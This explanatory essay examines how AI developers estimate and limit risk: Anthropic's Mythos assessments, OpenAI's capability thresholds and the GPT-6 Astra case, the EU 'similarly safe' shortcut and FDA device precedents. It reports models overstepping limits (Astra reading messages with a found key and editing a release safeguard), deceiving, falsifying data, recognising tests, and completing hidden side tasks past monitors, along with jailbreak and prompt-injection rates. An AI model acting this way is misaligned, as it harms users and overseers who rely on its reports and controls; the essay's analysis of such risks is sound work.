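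For this reason, Anthropic worries most about a model with consistent harmful goals, because such a model could wait for the best opportunities to cause harm. A model that misbehaves only in a few odd situations would probably miss most of those opportunities. Anthropic found no sign of consistent harmful goals in Mythos Preview, whose bad behaviour nearly always looked like an attempt to finish its assigned task.

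### What safeguards can reduce

Better alignment training lowers the attempt rate. Other safeguards lower the other terms in the formula, so a developer can reduce the risk without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the company in the example limits its new model to 2 million actions a year and has people or other software check risky actions before they take effect, so that only 5% of harmful attempts succeed. The expected harm falls to 2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 10, or 10, the same as the old model's, but the company loses four fifths of the work the model could have done.

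Much of Anthropic's internal monitoring happens after the model has acted, so it can limit the damage but can't stop the action. If a model slips a fault into an experiment and someone notices within days, researchers can usually correct it and look for others like it. This monitoring is a poor defence against harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of the model's weights.

Anthropic rated every protection it relied on across the six routes to harm as either "moderate" or "weak". Its case for a very low risk therefore depends on several partial protections working together. One of them is that staff don't fully trust the model, so they still review its code and check its important results. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. When a model makes fewer mistakes, its users have less reason to look for them, and they may miss the rare action that does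 serious damage.

### When greater ability makes a model safer

An experienced guide is probably safer than a novice on the same easy path, and the same applies to the invented models. If the new model did only the old model's job, with the same number of actions and the same limits on damage, its expected harm would be 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 1 = 5. That is half the old model's figure, even though the new model's attempts succeed five times as often.

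Capable models also make fewer honest mistakes, such as misreading a file or getting a calculation wrong. Anthropic leaves these out of its alignment assessment, so its conclusion that the risk rose doesn't mean that Mythos Preview did more harm of every kind. Suppose the old model makes an honest mistake in one in 1,000 actions, and the new model in one in 10,000. Each mistake does 0.1 units of damage in the old job and 1 unit in the wider job that the new model makes possible.

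| Expected harm a year | Old model, old job | New model, old job | New model, wider job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| Honest mistakes | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 110 | 15 | 1,500 |

Replacing the old model with the new one cuts total harm by 86% if the job stays the same, but multiplies it by nearly 14 if the job grows. A developer that compares the two models on the same tasks will see only the improvement. The wider job also brings benefits that the table leaves out, which may well justify some of the extra harm.

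A more capable model can also help with supervision. Anthropic has one AI model probe another for bad behaviour, and found Mythos Preview far more effective at this than its earlier models. It also uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the sealed-off computer systems where it tests models. This only works if the model does the job honestly, because a model that deliberately missed weaknesses would make its developer more confident while leaving it less safe.

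A model may behave better partly because it is more capable. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview's better scores partly to changes in training and partly to the model's greater "capacity for discernment". "Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined this link in older models. It gave each model a general capability score based on standard tests, then checked how closely the model's results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, do nothing extra for safety and still announce safety progress, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

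The link did not hold on every test. Scores on tests of social bias tended to track capability much less closely, and on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. The models in the paper are long out of date, and so are its exact correlations.

The paper's warning still applies to the expected-harm formula. A safety score that rises with ability can reflect a real improvement, because a model that understands its instructions better will break fewer of them. But greater ability probably also makes harmful attempts more likely to succeed and more damaging when they do. Someone who looks only at the safety score will see the improvement and miss these added risks.

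### Why the evidence has to improve too

Very low attempt rates are hard to prove. The new model in the example needs a rate below one in 5 million. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a developer would need about 15 million actions without a harmful attempt to be 95% confident of that. That is more actions than the model takes in a year, and the calculation assumes someone would notice every attempt.

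Developers used to have a much easier argument, that their models could not do serious harm even if they tried. If that is true, the attempt rate hardly matters. If only one in a million of the new model's harmful attempts succeeded, it could make such an attempt in one action in a hundred and the expected harm would still be only 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001 × 10, or 1.

Anthropic mostly gave up this argument with Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model might be able to do every task that the six routes to harm require, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic now relies mainly on the narrower claim that the model can't do these tasks reliably and in secret. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote out their reasoning at length, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time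 and Mythos Preview about 3.8%, which is still low but too high for a developer to treat as zero.

The same thing happened with tests of research ability. Anthropic had used a set of difficult research tasks to rule out dangerous skill, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research very much. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the tasks, and Anthropic stopped relying on the set. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities either. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be confident.

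Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still begins its main argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Its listed limitations include the possibility that those abilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

Good experience with earlier models becomes less reassuring for a similar reason. Anthropic argues that those models could not have hidden harmful goals through so much use, so their clean record is good evidence that they had none. A clean record is weaker evidence for a more capable model, which might just be better at hiding such goals. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases, so Anthropic gave past experience less weight than before.

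Anthropic had also deliberately tried to produce badly behaved models, to learn how easily training could go wrong. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models with consistent or well-hidden harmful goals. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. Mythos Preview is much more capable, which Anthropic says significantly limits its confidence that the result still applies.

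Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. When the company suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests the tests made the model look a little better than it was, but the result is less informative about rare behaviour in situations the tests didn't include.

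Anthropic treats real use as its best evidence because there is no test for the model to recognise. But real use can reveal a problem only after the model is already at work. Before staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, researchers spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment. They recommended going ahead, and the most worrying behaviour appeared later, during use. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

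Anthropic also disclosed errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during development. It didn't think they made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In one error, the software that scored the model's work could see its written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in a major part of training. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning out of the scoring. If a model earns rewards for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may become less useful to people who read it for signs of trouble.

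Anthropic concluded that keeping its safeguards at the same standard would not keep risk low as models improve, and that it had to improve the safeguards faster.

### What happened with later models

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and slightly less well behaved. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards.

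| What the model did | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Built a working attack in the Firefox test | 71% | 88% |
| Refused harmful coding requests | 95% | 90% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 94% | 86% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, no safeguards | 6% | 30% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% |

The results for web pages show that safeguards can make up for a less robust model. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 followed hidden instructions about five times as often as Mythos Preview, but neither model followed any with the updated safeguards. Anthropic had built these in response and planned to add them to its products.

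Mythos 5 is an awkward test of the mountain-guide explanation, because it was slightly more capable and slightly less careful than the earlier model. Wider access should also have increased the number of actions it took. Anthropic nevertheless kept its risk rating at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". It reasoned that the two models were similar overall and that Mythos 5 was no better at acting in secret. It also considered two new ways public release could lead to harm, through work at other AI developers and inside governments, and did not think Mythos 5 made either significantly more dangerous than Opus 4.8 already had.

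That may be right, but several small changes can add up. If each of the four numbers in the formula rose by 20%, expected harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). A phrase like "very low" is too imprecise to show whether a risk has doubled. The June system card calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment.

The card also disclosed that technical errors had again exposed some of the model's reasoning to the scoring process, in a small fraction of training episodes. Some of that training may have taken place before Anthropic's admission in April. Even so, the company had said that more capable models would leave less room for this kind of mistake.

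In September, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its risk assessment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A model's estimated risk can therefore rise because its developer has become less sure of the evidence, even if the model behaves no worse in tests.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better coding and reasoning, output up to 30% faster than the previous versions, and a lower price. These changes encourage people to give the models more work, which increases the number of actions in the formula.

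The tests of the new model's behaviour also became harder to interpret. Reviewers of Anthropic's automated tests used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewers found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

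The more often a model recognises tests, the more those tests can understate its rate of harmful attempts. Suppose a model never makes a harmful attempt when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. If it recognises 43% of tests, its true attempt rate is about 1.75 times the measured one, which a cautious developer could allow for. If it recognises 99% of them, the true rate is 100 times the measured one.

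## Safety requirements that rise with capability

A more capable model needs better behaviour or stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same, so many AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter safety requirements. Building rules similarly require more exits in a hall for 500 people than in a café for 20, even if neither has ever had a fire.

### How a threshold works

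OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI applies them in four steps:

1. Evaluate the model. Testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
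2. Compare the results with a written threshold.
3. Apply the safeguards that match the level the model has reached.
4. Decide whether the residual risk is low enough.

The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrate the first two steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and the best fifth scored about 31% or more, so OpenAI uses 31% as a warning level. Astra scored 56%. It exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests of whether a model could help a beginner, and on none of the four tests for the next, more dangerous level.

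A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines the threshold by this description rather than by a test score. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether a model fits the description using all the evidence, including test scores.

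The baseline uses a fixed year. If OpenAI moved that year forward annually, the ordinary tools in the baseline would soon include earlier AI models, and a new model could look harmless merely because its predecessors were already dangerous.

### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

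| Area | High | Critical | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a biological threat without human help | High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Critical |
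| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. It must also secure the model during development, mainly to prevent theft. If the model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before its staff use it on a large scale.

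A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might break into the systems its developer uses to train it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards. It committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had done so, and expected to update the framework before it built one.

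### Astra, from the first warning to release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its agentic work for risky actions, and paused any activity that didn't yet meet the new controls. The threshold did not change, but Astra had to meet tougher controls because OpenAI could not show that they were unnecessary. This rule is more cautious than waiting for proof of danger.

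On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

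According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks partly because of the finding about Astra and partly because its models had breached Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the breach, but the breach exposed weaknesses in the places where OpenAI trained and tested its models, and a more capable model would have made those weaknesses more dangerous.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. For Astra, it required monitoring for every use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't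 establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. The rule also covered Sol, which people were already using, so OpenAI was holding Sol to a stricter standard even though the model had not changed.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's experts had asked the model to attack a widely used web browser, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

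The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, though it chose the stricter reading.

When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI's position was that Astra might be Critical, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, though the company's post that day was more tentative. If OpenAI's promise to halt development took effect only on a formal designation, the company kept it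 without ever having to stop all work on the model.

By the time Astra went on sale on 3 September, OpenAI had added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, and had extended its live monitoring to most customers' work with tools. It reserved Astra's strongest cyber abilities for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue.

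### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

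This time the model's behaviour, rather than a new level of ability, decided the matter. OpenAI had defended the release of GPT-6 Astra partly by arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. GPT-6.1 would work more independently, so the company needed it to be at least as reliable as Astra, but it was apparently less reliable.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard can stop a product, because the company gave up a planned release. It is much weaker evidence of how strict the standard is, since a standard that one model fails may still be too low.

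OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In its November post "Managing frontier AI risk", it said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The release means that OpenAI judged the new model good enough, but the model may have improved or OpenAI may have relaxed its requirements. To tell which, outsiders would need results for the new model and an earlier one on the same tests, and a pass mark that OpenAI had fixed before seeing the results.

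### What the gains over GPT-5.6 Sol prove

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sums up the September release in seven points, and five of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. The system card for Astra and *Path to Astra* give these results, most of them from tests without the safeguards that customers' requests pass through:

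| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Drew a higher-severity flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Tried to get round a warning in simulated office work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target that was not part of its task | 55% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

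These large, consistent improvements are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like these. They do not establish whether Astra is safe enough, and the jailbreak result shows why.

Out of 100 harmful requests, Sol would answer 41 and Astra between 8 and 9, about a fifth as many. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage a little, because OpenAI created its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models that it had told to defeat earlier GPT models, so an older model should do badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist one attacker's techniques, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of the training.

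Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. With Sol, the chance would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards would block many of the answers, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker.

A successful jailbreak of Astra is also more useful to a criminal, because Astra is better at hacking. In this invented example, criminals send each model 10,000 harmful requests a year. Sol answers 4,100 of them, and one answer in 1,000 leads to a serious attack, for a total of about four attacks. Astra answers only 850, but one in 200 leads to a serious attack, so the total is again about four. Astra's much better refusal rate only offsets the greater harm from each answer. Both models are safe enough if the public would tolerate five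 such attacks a year, but not if it would tolerate only one.

### The 54,000 simulated tasks

The coding comparison resembles real work more than most safety tests do. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, and used another AI model to simulate the files and programs they worked with. A monitor then rated each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

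A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one case, someone asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret key inside a running service and used it to read workplace messages without asking for permission. In another case, Astra edited a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code. Neither model received a 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan.

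Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the data are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 69%. Astra also had minor flags on fewer tasks (13.6%, compared with 19.5% for Sol), but it was flagged more often for searching for passwords and keys.

About one in every 1,600 Astra tasks still gets a serious flag. A company that gave Astra a million similar tasks a day would see more than 600 serious flags daily. If customers gave Astra more than 2.15 times as much work as they had given Sol, the total number of flags would rise despite the lower rate.

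The halving may also not carry over exactly to real use. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company regards the result mainly as evidence about internal use. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding those tasks gives a similar reduction of 57%, but this only removes cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less to monitors than Sol's does, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

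Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but a similar test by an outside group, Britain's AISI, gave more reason for caution. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking challenge and what looked like accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's open-source software. This happened in 2 of 500 runs when AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

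All of this took place in a simulation, and Astra often considered that it might be in one, so AISI does not know how far the result applies to real systems. Still, two tests of similar misconduct gave rates of 0% and 12%, so a perfect score on one such test is not enough to rule out the behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found 17 cases of falsified data in 10,000 runs with Astra, compared with 36 in 100 with Sol. But Astra often mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

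*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the better-aligned behaviour may not be good news. OpenAI revised the system card six days after release to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

In the four-part claim, these comparisons are evidence about the difference in risk between M and B, but not about T, the level of risk that somebody is willing to accept. Sol's record can't establish T either, because OpenAI approved Sol as a model with High capability, and Astra's capability is Critical.

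OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate. It considers how capable the model is, how those capabilities could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and what risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

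Some of the evidence bears directly on adequacy. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards in place, and could see which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Their result is more informative than the refusal rate because it covers the whole system an attacker would face. However, a few companies working for a limited time can't try everything that criminals will.

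Under OpenAI's framework, staff must also set a measure of success and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number. The company keeps parts of its internal safeguards report private, partly because they could help attackers. Outsiders can see that OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable, but they can't check that conclusion against a stated limit, so a reader who accepts every test result could still reasonably disagree with the decision.

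### Companies that mark their own work

Nobody outside OpenAI wrote the thresholds, decided that Astra had crossed one or approved its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily. It also reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training. Days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, but they were judging their own models.

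A published threshold is still better than none. Because OpenAI had written down what Critical meant, outsiders could ask in August what it would do about Astra and notice that its promise to halt was vague. OpenAI also chose to publish unfavourable findings by AISI. And it gave up time and a finished model, which a company would be unlikely to do if its standard were only for show.

These are reasons to take the system seriously, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A company has the strongest incentive to find its safeguards sufficient when a delay would be most expensive. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports common industry standards and compatible international rules, including rules for when development should slow or stop. Such rules would do more to address the conflict of interest if someone other than the developer applied them.

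### Thresholds that move

OpenAI can also change its standard. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, and so stopped testing models before release for their power to manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its products. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous economic damage.

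One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because the risk is vague and hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies dropping a risk from their rules just as their models approach it.

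OpenAI still has obligations concerning persuasion, although it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets legal requirements, including the code (OpenAI, 2026). The code partly restores what OpenAI removed, but its definitions differ from those in the Preparedness Framework.

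The 2025 update also ended OpenAI's rule against releasing a model with more than "medium" risk. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to risk after safeguards, while the new High level describes a model's ability before them. A High model with good safeguards might therefore have passed under either version. The main loss was the fixed limit, which OpenAI replaced with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

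Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a similar system of critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. The two companies had access to much the same research and made opposite choices, so the evidence alone can't have determined which dangers they listed.

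Revisions can also make a standard stricter. OpenAI tightened its requirements in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as part of a broader tightening as models improve. If OpenAI could never revise its framework, it would still have one that specified no safeguards for Critical models. The timing of a revision is a better guide to whether it deserves suspicion than the fact that it was made. If a company raises a threshold after a model has crossed it, the old threshold has not served its purpose, even if there are good reasons for the new one.

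### Crossings that tests miss

A capability threshold works only if someone notices when a model passes it. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better tools or prompts than its testers did.

Safety training can make a model look less capable than it might be. Astra scored 63% on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the test's warning level of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. An assessor who read only the first score would have missed that the model might be above the warning level.

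Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but on at least one task it succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

A developer can guard against missed crossings by applying the stricter requirements at a score below the threshold. Suppose a test has a threshold of 50 and random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model whose true score is 52 has a 34% chance of scoring below 50 and being missed. If the developer acts at 45 instead, that chance drops to 8%. But a model with a true score of 47, below the threshold, would then trigger the stricter requirements about two times in three. Each false alarm delays useful work, but the delay may be justified when a missed crossing could lead to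 severe harm.

OpenAI accepted that drawback in August when it acted on a possibility it could not rule out. But staff were already training and using the model that prompted the warning. If Astra had reached the Critical level before 7 August, some of its development took place under controls meant for a less dangerous model. A test just before release is early enough for the High level, but the Critical level's requirements also apply during development, so developers have to test for it while the model is in training.

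## Approving a model because it resembles an earlier one

OpenAI took nearly four weeks to reach a decision after its first warning about Astra, which was a large step up from the model before it. Many releases are more modest, such as a cheaper or smaller version of a model the company already sells. Repeating every test on such a version could take weeks and reveal almost nothing new. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore includes a shortcut for a model that closely resembles an earlier one. US regulators have used a similar shortcut for medical devices since 1976, with some bad results.

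### The EU test for a "similarly safe" model

The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which came out in July 2025 and covers the most advanced models, contains the shortcut. Companies that sign up must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk separately, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well enough with a "safe reference model".

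A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have been through a full risk assessment, in which the company identifies and analyses the model's risks and judges whether they are acceptable. If the model qualifies through an assessment, the EU's AI Office must also have received the company's report. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. Under the code, a company is assumed to know enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

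The new model then has to pass three checks:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may ignore negligible measurement error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

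The company must leave a safety margin wide enough for its uncertainty about the scores and about the reference model. If the new model passes, several duties fall away:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Yes, unless the company can't find qualified ones | No |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Yes | No |
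| Update the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Yes, with some exceptions | No, if it passes for every risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the model's risk report | Where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

The company must still test the model itself, judge whether the risk is acceptable, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. But the company decides whether they do, and the chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve that decision before release. Because the company doesn't have to publish a summary, outsiders may have no way to check its reasoning.

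### A model that passes and a model that fails

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model that can search the web and write code, and wants to release two variants of it. The table uses invented scores to apply the test to the risk of cyberattacks.

| | Reference model | Cheaper version | Version with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 80 | 79 | 80 |
| Cyber benchmark | 62 | 62 | 62 |
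| Tools | Web search | Web search | Web search, a command line and access to live networks |
| Safeguards | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| New way to cause harm | | None | Carries out attacks itself |
| Verdict | | Similarly safe | Not similarly safe |

The cheaper version passes all three checks. The version with new tools has the same underlying model, but it fails the first check because it can break into a network by itself, which is a materially different way to cause harm. Its cyber score hasn't changed because the benchmark only tests whether models can find flaws in samples of code.

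Elsewhere, the chapter supports this result by listing access to tools as a source of risk, and additional tools as a possible reason to reassess a model already on sale. But the third check covers abilities, tendencies and safeguards, not tools, so a company that focused on that list could miss the problem. The chapter also calls for companies to evaluate a model with the tools they expect it to have. A benchmark in which the model had to break into a simulated network would probably have revealed the difference.

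Because the test applies to each risk separately, the version with new tools might still count as similarly safe for manipulation. The company would then need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices through two main routes. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) route. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the standard for this route as comparative. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

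The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA asks for more evidence as the relevant differences grow. Unlike an AI company under the EU code, the manufacturer can't sell the device until the FDA agrees.

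New features don't always rule out approval based on resemblance to an earlier product. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer can compare a urinary catheter that has a built-in thermometer with an ordinary catheter, because neither the catheter nor the thermometer changes the other's risk. But connecting an AI model to a live network does change the model's risk.

A predicate may have reached the market through comparison with an older device, which may have been compared with an even older one. The first device in the chain may have been on sale before the law took effect on 28 May 1976, and may never have had a safety review.

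Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to extend their own chains. In a study of 239 venture-backed firms, second products tended to clear faster if the firm compared them with its own earlier device (Nordqvist, 2026, *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times*). Some of those products may have been easier to review, but firms that want quick clearance will still notice the pattern.

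### The ancestry of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical study. The implant had a metal ball at the top of the thigh bone that moved inside a metal cup in the pelvis. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

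The ASR XL combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal moving against metal, and very large balls, 57 to 63 mm across. None of its predicates had all three features, so DePuy compared different features with different devices. Part of the case for the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's cartilage instead of a metal cup.

The metal-on-metal part of the ancestry led back to three hip implants from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other implants.

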